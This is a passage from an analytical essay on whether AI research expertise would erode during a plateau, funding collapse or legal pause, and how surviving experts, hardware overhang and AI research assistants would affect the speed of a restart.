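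Skills can also lose value without being forgotten. In *Technology Boom, Labor Reallocation, and Human Capital Depreciation* (2019), Johan Hombert and Adrien Matray followed skilled French workers who took their first jobs in information technology during the boom of the late 1990s. These workers started on wages about 5% higher than those of similar people in other industries, but fifteen years later they were earning about 6% less. Hombert and Matray argue that the technology changed so quickly that the workers' early skills soon became obsolete.

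Wages are an imperfect measure of skill because they also depend on how many other people can do the same work, and the boom had attracted many. But if the explanation is right, skills become obsolete because methods change. Methods would presumably change more slowly during a plateau in AI, so researchers' skills would stay current for longer. Someone who left AI research for five years during a plateau might return to find much of it familiar, whereas someone who left in 2021 and returned in 2026 would not. Researchers would still get out of practice, but they would have less new material to learn.

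### Which conditions AI research shares

The serious losses in these cases happened when several conditions were present at once. The Fogbank workers practiced a physical craft, secrecy kept their knowledge in one place, and production stopped completely. When they retired, nobody had learned the work from them. AI research shares some of these conditions, but to very different degrees.

Of these fields, neural network research depends least on physical craft. A researcher can store the exact program that trained a network, whereas nobody could store the exact raw material that went into Fogbank. Laboratory sciences also come to depend less on craft as they mature. Dennis gives the example of PCR, a method for copying DNA, which originally worked only in laboratories that had a technician with "golden hands". Manufacturers later built the procedure into machines that any laboratory could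 buy. Software libraries such as Torch and Theano did something similar for backpropagation. An archive still cannot record a cause that the original team never noticed, which was the problem with Fogbank. But a later team with the same code and data could at least rerun the training and change one thing at a time.

Secrecy is a greater danger to expertise now than it was around 2000, when most of the essential advice on training neural networks had already been published. Companies now keep many details of their largest training runs private. They probably have much better internal records than the Fogbank plant did, but those records may be of no use to anyone else if a company closes or abandons the work.

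Most of the field is unlikely to stop practising completely. A student can train a small network on an ordinary computer, so some people would continue even if nearly all the funding disappeared. Weapons designers can't stay in practice by exploding a small bomb, and a factory can't do so by building a tenth of an airliner. But training small networks doesn't give people experience with faults that appear only in very large training runs. Livermore's early failures and Lockheed's trouble with its shorter plane suggest that experience with one system carries over only partly to another.

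The supply of successors is probably the most important condition, and money alone can't restore it quickly. MacKenzie and Spinardi thought the decisive loss would come when the last designers had nobody to teach, and the departments Waldinger studied suffered most when they lost the people who attracted others. AI has an advantage because newcomers learn faster. If training a capable researcher takes two or three years instead of ten, a field can rebuild from a smaller group, as long as that group still exists and students want to join it.

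None of the factory estimates is a suitable forgetting rate for AI. For published methods and code, the rate is probably close to Thompson's, near zero as long as someone can still run the programs. Lockheed is a better comparison for a team that operates one company's largest systems. Such a team could lose much of its experience within a year if its members left and newcomers replaced them.

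## Where AI expertise sits in 2026 and whether a plateau would scatter it

AI progress is speeding up in December 2026, so a plateau is still hypothetical. The clearest sign comes from pretraining, the stage in which a language model learns to predict a vast collection of text. Researchers measure how well it has learned by the loss, the average of −log p over unseen text, where p is the probability the model gave to what came next. In November OpenAI published the losses of 13 models it had trained since 2022, measured on its own private code. Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, calculated that the loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and has fallen by 0.156 a year since then, about seven times as fast. Epoch AI, a research institute, found acceleration on three of four measures of what models can do, though it dates the change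 to the arrival of "reasoning" models in late 2024.

If progress stalled, far more expertise would be at stake than in any earlier downturn. But about ten companies hold the most advanced part of it, and hardly anyone else has the computers to practise it.

### How many people work at the frontier

Developers rarely publish a count of the people who build their largest models. In an interview with Core Memory, *How OpenAI Shapes Its Research And What's Next* (2025), OpenAI's chief research officer, Mark Chen, put the core research group at about 500 people, in a company of thousands, working on about 300 projects. He remembered closer to 20 people when he joined in 2018. The group has probably grown since the interview.

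*RL Environments and RL for Science* (Kourabi and Patel, 2026), a survey of how the laboratories train their models, mentions ten companies with large models of their own. Six are American (Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and xAI) and four are Chinese (Alibaba, DeepSeek, Moonshot and Z.ai). If each had a core group the size of OpenAI's, the total would be 5,000 people. That is probably too high, because several of these companies are much smaller, but half that number would still be 50 times Bengio's estimate of about 50 deep learning experts in early 2014.

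The companies compete for a much smaller number of leaders. Chen said that there was "a pool of talent" and that everyone in the business knew who was in it. Before Meta hired anyone from OpenAI, it approached half of Chen's direct reports, and all of them refused. He said he aimed to keep the key people and rely on OpenAI's ability to train new ones, rather than hold on to everybody. A research chief who has just lost staff to a rival is likely to say that, but it fits Waldinger's finding that German university departments suffered most when they lost their leading scientists.

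### General skill and experience of the largest runs

Many people can now train a neural network. Chen called the field "very shallow", though he admitted that the last couple of years had added some depth. He advised newcomers to spend three to six months on one project, such as reproducing DQN, a network that learned to play Atari games. He learned that way in the evenings while working as a trader on Wall Street.

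Newcomers also have plenty to read. In *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, Patel and Han (2026) found an openly published language model recipe and a new public collection of text for every year from 2019 to 2025. Each recipe covers a model's design, starting weights and learning rates. The two researchers trained models on combinations of recipe and text, using up to 10¹⁹ operations per model. Over the period, the newer recipes made training 3.7 times as efficient and the newer text made it 12 times as efficient. A chip that sustains 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second would finish their largest run in about seven hours. A student with a small budget can therefore learn most of what the laboratories of the 1990s passed on by word of mouth, and a good deal about choosing data.

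One of the largest runs, at 10²⁵ operations, would be a million times the size of Patel and Han's largest and would take the same chip about 800 years. Developers instead spread the work over many thousands of chips, which creates new problems, such as frequent chip failures. If a chip fails once every five years on average, a student with one chip could finish a doctorate without seeing a failure, but a team with 100,000 chips would see about 55 a day.

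The web page *GPT 4.5* quotes OpenAI staff describing such problems with a model they had trained. No single cluster of machines had enough computing power, so they could not reuse the system that had trained GPT-4 and had to make several clusters work together. Early on, they expected training to take about two years, but the estimate fell as they fixed faults during the run. One bug was easy to dismiss because it crashed the program only once every hundred or thousand steps, but the team made a point of tracking it down. Staff spent much of their time watching the loss, and about half the things that looked alarming turned out to be harmless.

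Hinton's 2010 guide described the same ability, tracing a failure to its cause, on a much smaller scale. At today's scale, the cause may be a broken chip, corrupted data, a programming error or a mistake in the method, and few people have seen enough cases to tell them apart.

Some methods are also worthwhile only in large training runs. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, gives a hypothetical example of a design that makes training 1.1 times as efficient at 10²⁰ operations and four times as efficient at 10²⁵. Some methods even make small runs worse. Researchers limited to small experiments might sensibly reject such methods, much as researchers in the 1990s gave up on extra layers.

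### What the companies publish

Companies that release their model weights publicly tend to explain more about how they trained them. Kourabi and Patel report that DeepSeek used 24,667 programming tasks taken from public code to train its V3.2 model, and that Moonshot's system can run more than 10,000 practice environments at once. These details would help a later team estimate the work involved, but the team would still have to build the system itself.

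The leading American companies publish less. Anthropic's chief science officer, Kaplan (2026), writes in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that laboratories rarely share even their models' loss over time. When OpenAI released its own figures, Pachocki (2026) said in *Perplexity and Intelligence* that the decision had taken some thought because it would show competitors where the company stood. OpenAI released the results but not how it got them.

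Training data is becoming more secret too. Every developer could start pretraining from the same internet. In the later stage, reinforcement learning, a model attempts tasks and training strengthens whatever led to success. Somebody has to write those tasks. Kourabi and Patel counted more than 35 young companies selling them, mostly under exclusive contracts. Prime Intellect is one of the few exceptions and shares its tasks openly.

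While the companies survive, secrecy mainly keeps rivals out. But after a bankruptcy or merger, a new owner could hold all the private code and logs without employing anyone who understood them, as happened with NCR and the patents on convolutional networks.

### If the methods stopped improving but customers kept paying

Suppose that bigger training runs and new ideas stopped producing better models, but people kept paying for the existing ones. Researchers looking for the next method would have the least to do. Chen told Core Memory that OpenAI spends more computing power on exploration than on training the models it releases. He and a colleague rank all the projects every month or two and refuse computing power to some. If exploration stopped yielding results for several years, the company would have a strong reason to use those chips to serve paying customers instead.

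Chen was confident that OpenAI would not let product work crowd out research, because good research brings in the money. That policy is plausible while the research succeeds, but AT&T also valued its laboratory highly and later cut the laboratory's budget.

Many of the explorers would move to product teams in the same company. They would have jobs and good computers but would still be dispersed. Others would start companies to pursue methods their employers had turned down. A few might go to trading firms, the reverse of Chen's route.

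The teams that run the largest training jobs would probably stay together for longer. Companies would still need to train new models as events, software and customers' habits changed, and each run would keep the team in practice at that size. The teams would get less practice at scaling up, which caused much of the trouble with GPT-4.5, because nobody would pay for a run ten times as big without expecting a better model.

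OpenAI has already been through something like this in pretraining. According to Kourabi and Patel, it built its flagship models on a single pretrained model, GPT-4o, for about 18 months and made all its gains in later stages of training. The Information's *Why OpenAI Should Worry About Google's Pretraining Prowess* reported that OpenAI had struggled with pretraining while Google improved at it. In December 2025, Chen said the company had spent half a year "building that muscle of pre-training" and assembling a strong team for it.

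The next big pretrained model, code-named Spud, came in about March 2026, roughly nine months after that effort began. In the forum post *gw's Shortform*, gw (2026) points out that the bend in Cotra and Denain's graph appears at the same time. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, had described Spud as two years of research coming to fruition together. On gw's reading, much of the sudden acceleration is one company catching up after a stall. gw offers this only as a baseline that other explanations should have to beat.

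OpenAI trained GPT-4.5 during the same period, so it had not simply forgotten how to pretrain. Epoch AI thinks it chose to concentrate on later stages because they gave a better return for each extra unit of computing power. Rebuilding this one neglected activity took nine months under about the best conditions one could hope for, since the company had kept its money, its machines and most of its staff. Its researchers had meanwhile gone on producing ideas that nobody had yet combined in a large run, so other skills can evidently stay in use while one is idle.

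### If the money ran out

A collapse in funding would do more damage, because companies would have to cut staff whether or not their research was going well. Small suppliers would probably fail first. Most firms that sell training tasks have fewer than 20 employees and one to three customers, so losing one contract could put them out of business.

Such a business can lose its market position quickly, as Scale AI did. It sold training data to all the main laboratories and took in more than $1.4 billion in 2024. Meta then absorbed most of it, and several of the other laboratories stopped buying because they did not want Meta to know what data they wanted. Some of Scale's staff joined Meta's own AI group, mostly as managers or to work on safety and testing. In a general collapse there would be many rescues like this. A takeover can keep part of a team together, but it tends to cut the team off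 from the people it used to work with.

Developers that depend on investors or the stock market would suffer next. Google would be better placed because of its large advertising income, and it could hire leading people from failing rivals, as NEC did when AT&T shrank. It would have less reason to hire a whole group, because an employer that already has engineers to run its clusters wants only the two or three people with the best ideas. The rest of a 500-person laboratory would have to look for work separately.

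Most AI researchers who lost their jobs in a plateau would easily find other work. Banks, software firms and any company that uses AI would want them, so small grants like those that kept Soviet scientists in research would not keep them there. Universities could hire some of the others but could not give them large clusters to work on. They would get out of practice with large training runs, but they would train students, which they would not do at a bank.

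Bankruptcies would also put many chips up for sale, perhaps cheaply enough for universities and small companies to run bigger experiments than they can today, though they would still need money for electricity.

### If a law or an agreement stopped the work

A forum post, *Employee Incentives Make AGI Lab Pauses More Costly*, looks at what would happen if one laboratory stopped developing more capable models while its rivals carried on. The people who train its best models would have the least to do. They also have the highest status and the longest service, so they could rally other employees against the decision. OpenAI's staff had already shown their power by threatening to leave together after the board dismissed Sam Altman. Anyone who left would take valuable skills and secrets to a competitor. The paused laboratory would fall behind while the competitor sped up, possibly into the kind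 of development the pause was meant to avoid. A company that foresaw this would be reluctant to pause.

The post's author admits to knowing almost nothing about how these companies are run, but Chen's account of the contest with Meta supports the argument. He told Core Memory that his staff stayed for a fraction of what Meta offered because they believed in OpenAI's research. A laboratory that had stopped its main research would no longer give them that reason to stay.

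*Employee Incentives Make AGI Lab Pauses More Costly* suggests remedies including early warning, a standing plan for reorganisation and paid leave. One commenter proposed giving every employee a "pause role", a second project or team to join during a pause. Another thought reassigning staff would be easier than it sounds, because software companies often move people between very different teams, and those who keep the servers running do not much care what the servers are doing. This commenter expected only a fairly small number of researchers to need new subjects.

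If every laboratory had to stop, researchers would have no rival to join, and the argument would be much weaker. The post therefore recommends pause agreements between companies, though one commenter thought that even these would fail unless several major governments passed laws. The pause would also have to cover the countries researchers could move to. Another commenter expected governments to nationalise the laboratories and forbid researchers to emigrate or work for anyone else, and doubted that the work would then stop at all. These measures would keep teams together in secret and under one employer, much as the weapons laboratories did.

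Keeping researchers on the payroll would not be very expensive by the industry's standards. Paying 5,000 of them $1 million a year each would cost $5 billion, half what Chen guessed Meta could spend on talent annually. But people on paid leave would not be practising their skills, and after three or four years many would have found something else to do and the rest would be rusty.

The effect on expertise would therefore depend on what the rules still allowed. Pachocki has proposed that companies set "common limits", partly in terms of loss, and agree not to cross each one until they can better understand and monitor their models. Laboratories could keep training up to the limit, so their teams would keep working. Kaplan welcomes shared measures but sees three drawbacks in basing a limit on loss. Loss does not reflect gains from reinforcement learning, so a company could keep improving its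 models that way without crossing the limit.

Under a limit on loss, training runs would shrink as methods improved, because a model could reach the permitted loss with fewer chips. The people who operate the largest clusters would gradually lose practice. A limit on computing power would let them keep running clusters of the same size, but neither rule would give anyone experience with larger ones.

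Some people expect a pause or slowdown soon. *Misaligned Incentives in Pause Scenarios* called one "pretty likely" after a run of security incidents in 2026, especially a hack involving the AI company Hugging Face. Its author had favoured a pause but grew warier of it after talking to someone from another research group.

### Share prices, pay and students

Of the three kinds of slowdown, a loss of funding has the most visible warning signs. On 5 November 2026 the technology-heavy Nasdaq Composite index fell 5.5%, to about 12% below its October record, according to The Next Web's *AI stocks suffer their biggest sell-off in months...* (2026). An index of chip makers fell by a quarter over October and November.

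Share prices matter for expertise because the companies pay many of their staff partly in shares. Anthropic sold its first public shares at $83 on 19 November. They fell below that price within a week, as Terrats reported in Fortune's *Is Anthropic's IPO a boom or a bust?* (2026), but by 4 December they were about 45% above it, at roughly $120. For an employee whose savings are mostly in the company, a swing like that is worth years of salary. Shares give staff a reason to stay while the price is rising, and a sharp fall would weaken that incentive just when the company had less cash to replace it. One commenter on the pause argument suggested that laboratories should pay mainly in money that would keep its value if the work stopped. Another wanted them to buy back employees' existing shares.

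Demand for the products is much steadier. OpenAI reported 1.2 billion weekly users in *DevDay 2026 Recap* (2026), and Google's Gemini app has passed a billion monthly users. A service that so many people rely on needs engineers to run it, and its owner would try hard to keep them. Nvidia's quarterly revenue, which Xinhua reports doubled in a year to $115.8 billion, is weaker evidence because most of it comes from companies spending on AI in the hope of future income, and that spending would vanish in a collapse.

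Those engineers would not necessarily keep research going, just as NCR's cheque readers did not. Large revenues would protect the teams that train and run current models much more than they would protect someone working on an idea that might produce results in ten years.

Computer science enrolment is already falling in the United States. *Preliminary Fall Enrollment Trends* (National Student Clearinghouse Research Center, 2026) reports that enrolment in computer and information science fell in autumn 2026 by 12.4% at four-year colleges, 12.3% at two-year colleges and 10.4% among graduate students. Stanford awarded 70 fewer bachelor's degrees in the subject than the year before, a drop of almost 14% (Bensen, *Fewer computer science students graduate from Stanford. What comes next?*, 2026). Those graduates mostly chose the subject some years ago. Carleton College in Minnesota has 73 computer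 science students in their final year and 34 in the year below, according to MarketWatch (2026).

These declines are less of a threat to AI research than they look. At the University of Tennessee in Knoxville, the number of undergraduates in the subject fell from 672 to 555 in a year, but it had been 291 in 2015. Frontier laboratories worldwide employ perhaps a few thousand researchers, so even a much smaller supply of graduates would be enough. The number of doctoral students, the most likely recruits, fell by only 0.5% across all subjects, while the number of master's students fell by 3.7%. The Clearinghouse does not give a separate figure for doctorates in computing, so the fall in graduate students in computing could be mostly in master's courses. Some future researchers will also come from other subjects, as Chen did from mathematics and finance. ABC News' *AI boom means everyone wants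 to dabble in computer science* (2026) describes growing interest in the field among students majoring in other subjects.

The reason for the fall is also new. In the 1990s, Bengio's students avoided neural networks because reviewers disliked them, whereas today's students seem to be avoiding computing largely because they fear that AI will do the work. A plateau might ease that fear and bring some of them back, or it might make the subject look stale. Their response would probably affect the supply of successors more than anything the present figures show.

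### Whether safety researchers would go first

Safety researchers study how to keep AI systems under control and test them for dangerous behaviour. A company under financial pressure might see these researchers as a cost that brings in no revenue. Microsoft set a clear precedent in March 2023 when it dismissed its entire ethics and society team during a round of 10,000 job cuts, as Platformer reported at the time, though it kept a separate office for responsible AI.

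Safety teams have broken up in good times too. OpenAI promised a fifth of its computing power to long-term safety, which impressed one commenter under *Employee Incentives Make AGI Lab Pauses More Costly*. OpenAI disbanded the team responsible for that work in May 2024, less than a year after announcing it, when both of its leaders had resigned. The episode shows that such a team can depend heavily on one or two people. Because money was not the cause, it is not evidence that a safety team would be the first to go in a recession.

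Two cases are too few to settle the question, and the answer probably differs between kinds of safety work. Companies need people to test a model before release and to stop customers from misusing it, so those jobs are tied to the product. Six companies, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, have agreed with the White House to set up internal safety teams by the end of 2026, according to Reuters. The agreement is voluntary, but breaking it would embarrass them. The jobs of researchers who study the risks of systems far more capable than today's would be at greater risk. If progress stalled for technical reasons, their subject would seem less urgent, and if funding collapsed, companies would find it hard to justify paying for this research over work that brought in customers.

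A legal pause would have the opposite effect. Under Pachocki's proposal, the companies could not move past a limit until they understood their models better, so the length of the pause would depend on progress in safety research. Commenters on the forum post wanted laboratories to be ready to move everybody into that research. This would create a shortage of experienced people to lead the newcomers, much as the expert-systems boom did. The commenters who had thought about it most wanted safety to take up a large share of the work well before any pause began.

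### Losing skill while progress continues

People can also lose expertise without a slowdown. AI now writes most of the code at the leading laboratories and does a growing share of their research. Davidson (2026) estimates in *Updates from METR report* that this extra labour has already made AI research about twice as fast.

The skill most at risk is probably working out why a training run has gone wrong. People learn it by investigating many faults, most of them routine. If an AI system handles the routine ones, engineers will see only the few it can't solve, without having practised on easier cases. The GPT 4.5 team learned to tell harmless fluctuations in the loss from serious ones by misjudging them about half the time.

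New staff would feel this more than experienced ones, who learned before the change. ABC News reports that companies have slowed their hiring of junior software developers. If laboratories do the same, they will give up some of the simple work that used to teach researchers the trade. The loss of training could go unnoticed for years.

Much of what people lose this way may not matter. Speech engineers, for example, had less need of their methods for adapting to each speaker once deep networks arrived. If AI systems can reliably diagnose training faults, human skill at it might become dispensable too, at least while those systems keep running. One commenter on the forum post expected self-improving AI to let laboratories replace talent with computing power altogether.

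Nobody seems to have measured whether AI researchers are losing skill. A laboratory could test this cheaply by planting a known fault in a small training run once a year, asking some of its staff to find it without help from AI, and comparing their times with those from the year before. It would learn most from the people it had hired since AI began writing the code.

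## How surviving expertise would change the speed of a restart

A common argument against pausing AI development is that progress would return too fast afterwards. Once companies could use the overhang of computing power built up during the pause, capabilities might jump almost overnight, leaving little time to test the new systems. A longer pause would mean a bigger jump. Opponents of an indefinite pause add that governments might foresee this jump and keep extending the pause because they were afraid to end it.

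The argument depends on the people who can use the hardware still being available and ready to start. If they had dispersed, the chips would go unused until somebody rebuilt the teams. A simple calculation suggests that rebuilding them would usually take years rather than decades, and that AI systems able to do research could cut this to little more than a year.

### What the overhang argument assumes

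The essay *Are there examples of overhang for other technologies* describes the basic case, in which governments ban all progress in AI capabilities for five years and then lift the ban completely. In this scenario, progress is then extremely rapid until capabilities return to their earlier trend.

Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder* gives a more alarming version in its criticism of a proposed international deal that would stop software progress from about 2030 but let computing power grow about 100-fold by 2033 and another 100-fold by 2040. The worry is that, if the deal collapsed, the added computing power would speed up an "intelligence explosion", a burst of progress in which AI systems design better AI systems. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimates that every tenfold increase in computing power would make such a burst about five times as fast. At that rate,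 a burst that would otherwise have lasted a year would take about two weeks if the deal collapsed in 2033, and less than a day if it collapsed in 2040.

Those figures assume continued spending on chips. If computing power per dollar doubled every two years, a fixed budget would buy only 2.8 times as much after three years. The recent growth has come mainly from bigger budgets. Josh You, in *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, puts Anthropic's spending on computing at nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, or close to $40 billion a year, compared with $433 million in 2023. A hundredfold rise in three years is therefore plausible while funding lasts, but the overhang would be much smaller after funding collapsed.

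According to AI Impacts' *Cruxes for overhang*, a limit on training would lead to a later burst of progress only if somebody evades or suddenly reverses the limit, and if progress can then catch up with where it would otherwise have been. Surviving expertise matters for the second condition, because progress can't catch up unless somebody knows how to make it.

History offers little direct evidence. *Are there examples of overhang for other technologies* answers "No". A commenter on it checked the total tonnage of many countries' navies from 1865 to 2011. The US navy seemed to catch up after the interwar period, when treaties restricted warships, and Italy's may have too, but no other great power's navy did.

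AlexNet's history is a closer test of the premise about people. Suitable graphics cards were on sale for about two years before AlexNet won the 2012 ImageNet competition, but almost nobody outside a few laboratories used them to train deep networks.

### A restart with invented numbers

Suppose that exploiting the waiting hardware takes W expert-years of work. N experts remain when work resumes, a number that depends on how many left and on the forgetting rate among those who stayed. Their number then grows at a constant rate g. After t years there are Ne^(gt) experts, and together they have done N(e^(gt) − 1)/g expert-years of work. Setting this equal to W gives the time needed:

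T = ln(1 + gW/N)/g

The numbers in the table are invented to show how the formula behaves. W is 2,000 expert-years throughout.

| Growth rate g, per year | Time for the number of experts to double | Years needed with 2,000 experts | With 400 | With 40 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Never | 1.0 | 5.0 | 50 |
| 0.07 | 10 years | 1.0 | 4.3 | 21.5 |
| 0.35 | 2 years | 0.9 | 2.9 | 8.3 |
| 0.5 | 17 months | 0.8 | 2.5 | 6.5 |
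| 1.0 | 8 months | 0.7 | 1.8 | 3.9 |

At a growth rate of 0.5, a field that kept all 2,000 of its experts would need about ten months, and one that lost 98% of them would need six and a half years. The second field starts with a fiftieth of the experts but takes only eight times as long, because the survivors train other people, who train others in turn. By the time they finish, the original 40 experts have grown to 1,040. When few experts remain, losing half of them adds about one doubling time, or 17 months in this example.

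The work is also unevenly spread over those six and a half years. The group has done only 16% of the work by the halfway point, and does more than half of it in the last 17 months. To outsiders this would look like several disappointing years followed by a burst. A government could be badly wrong to take the slow start as a sign that the danger had passed.

The growth rate of the number of experts hardly affects how long a restart takes if a field still has 2,000 of them, but largely determines it if only 40 remain. If the skill can be learned only through apprenticeship, each expert trains one apprentice at a time, and training takes ten years, then the number of experts doubles every ten years and a restart from 40 takes more than two decades. Dennis reported that an astrophysicist needed roughly ten years to become a good weapons designer. At the other extreme, Peter Lee's account of Microsoft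 going from four deep learning experts to 70 in three years implies a continuous growth rate of about 0.95 per year, but Microsoft had plenty of engineers to retrain and help from Toronto.

General machine learning expertise would probably recover at something like Microsoft's rate, since so many people can already train a small network. Skill at managing the largest training runs would recover more slowly, because newcomers need a large run to learn on and even a rich company can afford only a few at a time. Hiring more beginners would not help much if most of them could only watch.

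The formula leaves out several things that would lengthen the delay. Experts who are teaching have less time for their own work, and 40 people working for 40 different employers would need time to form a team. They may also have to persuade somebody to pay for the restart, which could be difficult after a recent failure in the field. But good records would reduce W, because the experts would not have to rediscover settings already written down. If there are no experts, the formula gives an infinite delay, which is wrong because outsiders can reinvent a method.

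Meanwhile, hardware would keep improving. By the end of the ten-year plateau in the earlier example, a dollar would buy 32 times as much computing power as it did at the start. A field with 2,000 experts would finish catching up ten months later, when a dollar would buy about 42 times as much as at the start. A field with 40 experts would finish when it would buy about 300 times as much. Losing experts would therefore delay the jump, and could also make it larger if chip makers did not slow down too.

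### How far hardware can replace people

The calculation treats work as something only experts supply, but researchers with more computing power can run more experiments. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a formula from the researcher Ryan Greenblatt in which the speed of software progress is proportional to

(labour)^0.55 × (computing power for research)^0.45.

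With 2% of its researchers and the same computing power, a field would progress at about 12% of its former speed. If computing power had grown 32-fold during a ten-year plateau, the field would reach about 55%, so the added hardware would make up for much of the loss of researchers as soon as work restarted. A small group could replace some of the lost experience with trial and error.

This is probably too optimistic for such an extreme case. The two exponents describe companies with plenty of both inputs, and nobody has tested them on a field that has lost nearly all its staff. Tadepalli points out that computing power without researchers "has nothing worth running". A few inexperienced researchers could easily spend a huge budget repeating the same mistake, especially if they could not tell whether an experiment had failed because of a broken chip or a bad idea.

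### AI systems as a store of expertise

When AT&T broke up its neural network group, the group's cheque reader stayed in use, but it couldn't explain how to build another one. An AI system in 2026 can explain how to train a network, write the code and look for the fault when training fails. Researchers retire or get out of practice, but the system keeps these abilities as long as its weights are preserved. A company could therefore preserve a good deal of expertise by keeping the weights, the code and a few machines able to run them, which would cost far less than paying thousands of researchers.

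The laboratories also have logs of past training runs, which show what engineers did when something went wrong. *Large Language Models Can Explain Experts Better Than Experts Themselves* (2026) argues that such records can capture know-how that people cannot put into words. Older methods of collecting this tacit knowledge rely on experts to explain themselves, but a language model can infer their reasons from many examples of their decisions and write them down for beginners. Applied to a laboratory's logs, this might recover a rule for when to ignore a sudden rise in the loss, even if the engineers had never stated it.

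But logs can only help people who have them. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, was allowed to study confidential evidence for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). The public version omits most of the evidence METR found most informative, which Anthropic removed to protect information "that could accelerate other AI developers". So the company has valuable knowledge in a form it can show to outsiders. If Anthropic closed and its files disappeared, the public report would not replace them.

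Stored AI systems would also go out of date. A system's knowledge stops at the end of its training, and after a ten-year plateau the chips and software would have changed. People would have to give the system new manuals or retrain it. That seems much easier than training an expert from nothing, but it would still need someone who could tell whether the system's advice worked.

### AI systems as researchers

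AI systems can add to a small group's labour as well as advise it. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) estimates how much labour they already add at Anthropic. The estimate starts from METR's finding that Anthropic's capabilities improved about twice as fast between October 2025 and October 2026 as in the year before. Cotra works at METR but did not see the unredacted report.

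Capabilities depend on computing power as well as methods, so methods must have improved more than twice as fast, perhaps two to three times given uncertainty about AI's share. Finding better methods takes both experiments and labour. If the two matter equally, progress grows with the square root of labour, so labour must have increased four to nine times. Researchers also use up the easy ideas first, so sustaining the new pace takes more labour every month. Cotra estimates roughly ten times, with wide uncertainty, and Anthropic's staff informally report about twelve.

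If the 40 surviving experts and everyone they trained worked ten times as fast, the restart would begin with the equivalent of 400 experts and take 2.5 years instead of 6.5. If AI systems instead added the equivalent of 1,000 experts at the start, for a total of 1,040, it would take about 1.3 years. That assumes the AI workforce grows at the same rate as the human one, which is reasonable if the group can buy chips to run more copies. If the AI workforce stayed at 1,000 and only the number of people grew, the restart would take about 1.9 years.

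Tadepalli thinks estimates like METR's overstate AI's contribution. METR attributed 80% of Anthropic's acceleration to AI, but Tadepalli puts the share below half after accounting for the extra computing power a company has reason to buy for experiments when its researchers work faster. Greenblatt's formula implies that ten times as much labour with the same computing power would make progress only 3.5 times as fast. But extra labour would help more in a restart after a long plateau, because chips would be plentiful and experts scarce.

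The AI Futures Project's estimate of a fivefold speedup also makes more sense if AI systems do the research. By Greenblatt's formula, a tenfold increase in computing power makes progress 2.8 times as fast if people do the research. If the same chips also run ten times as many AI researchers, progress could be up to ten times as fast. The estimate lies between these two figures. Forethought's warning therefore depends on whoever breaks the deal having AI systems that can already do the research, not on human experts being ready to start.

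### What language models may miss

Collins, whose study of laser builders showed how much laboratories learn from one another in person, doubts that language models can learn what an expert community knows. *Large Language Models and Scientific Discourse* (Collins and Thorne, 2026) starts from a test Collins had given to physicists who study gravitational waves. He sent them a paper in which a physics professor attacked their standard kind of detector. One physicist called the paper professionally done, but they all chose not to study it further. They had never heard of the author or the journal, the style seemed wrong, and the paper resembled other attacks on relativity that they considered out of date.

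Hardly any of those criteria are written down. The physicists learned them as students and by talking within small groups of people who trusted one another. Collins and Thorne argue that language models learn from written text, which doesn't include those conversations. The models are therefore most reliable on settled subjects and least reliable on new research, where little of the discussion has been written down.

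Collins and Thorne's laser example shows how unwritten knowledge arises. Somebody working from a circuit diagram would naturally put the heavy capacitor on the bench, and the laser would not work. Members of a successful group hung the capacitor upside down above the top electrode, which shortened the connecting lead and so reduced its inductance, its resistance to sudden changes in current. People could copy the arrangement without understanding why it mattered, and the explanation was published only later. By then new unwritten tricks were in use elsewhere, so they think the written record never catches up with an active field.

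Surviving expertise could matter most in a restart for choosing what to work on. A plateau might leave thousands of unused ideas in papers, and an AI system would have to decide which ones deserved an expensive experiment. If it had learned from those papers, it might give too much weight to popular ideas. Experienced researchers would also make mistakes, but they would remember failures that nobody had published.

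Collins and Thorne go further and say that language models appear to get cleverer only because people write more text for them to learn from or correct them by hand. That does not fit what is happening in AI companies. Anthropic's improved methods are mostly secret, so AI could not have learned them from the public literature, but METR found that AI was probably responsible for most of the continuing acceleration. Collins and Thorne did much of their testing in the spring of 2025, on systems that are now old.

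Collins and Thorne's objection is also weaker in an AI laboratory than in physics. They count e-mails and text messages between people who know one another as part of conversation, and a company can give its AI agents access to those messages. The agents also write code and run experiments alongside the staff. Collins and Thorne accept that a language model might one day join an expert group and learn from its talk, though they think it would first need something like a student's structured training. After a long dispersal, there would be no group to join. The model would have the old messages but could not ask their writers what they meant.

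### Losing access to the AI systems

How much AI could help a restart would depend on which of the three kinds of slowdown came before it. If methods stopped improving but customers kept paying, companies would keep their best systems running. If funding collapsed, the weights could pass to a new owner with little interest in research, or to a creditor who only stored them. Systems whose weights are already public would survive either way, because nobody can recall all the copies.

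A legal pause would treat AI agents that do research as part of the activity it was meant to limit. Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, propose that each company log everything it runs on its chips and publish how much of that computing goes to making models more capable. Computing used by AI agents to look for better training methods would count towards that figure. Regulators might also withdraw the strongest systems. Either rule would remove most of the agents' extra labour while it was in force, and so would a strict limit on chips, since the agents need chips to run.

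Unless companies had to delete the weights, though, the AI labour would return on the day the rule ended. A company can restart a stored AI system much more easily than a person can resume a career after ten years away. A legal pause that preserved the weights and let hardware accumulate would probably lead to a faster restart than any other kind of slowdown.

### How much progress comes from better methods

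The overhang argument is strongest if progress comes mainly from more computing power. Recent figures from Anthropic suggest that better methods have also contributed a great deal. On 4 December 2026, Anthropic's co-founder Sam McCandlish said that most of the Claude models released that year, including some that had advanced the frontier, had taken fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train. Outside estimates had generally been too high. McCandlish said that much of the recent gain had come from improved algorithms and not just from more computing power, according to 凤凰网's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), a Chinese news report. But he still regarded computing power as an important foundation for research.

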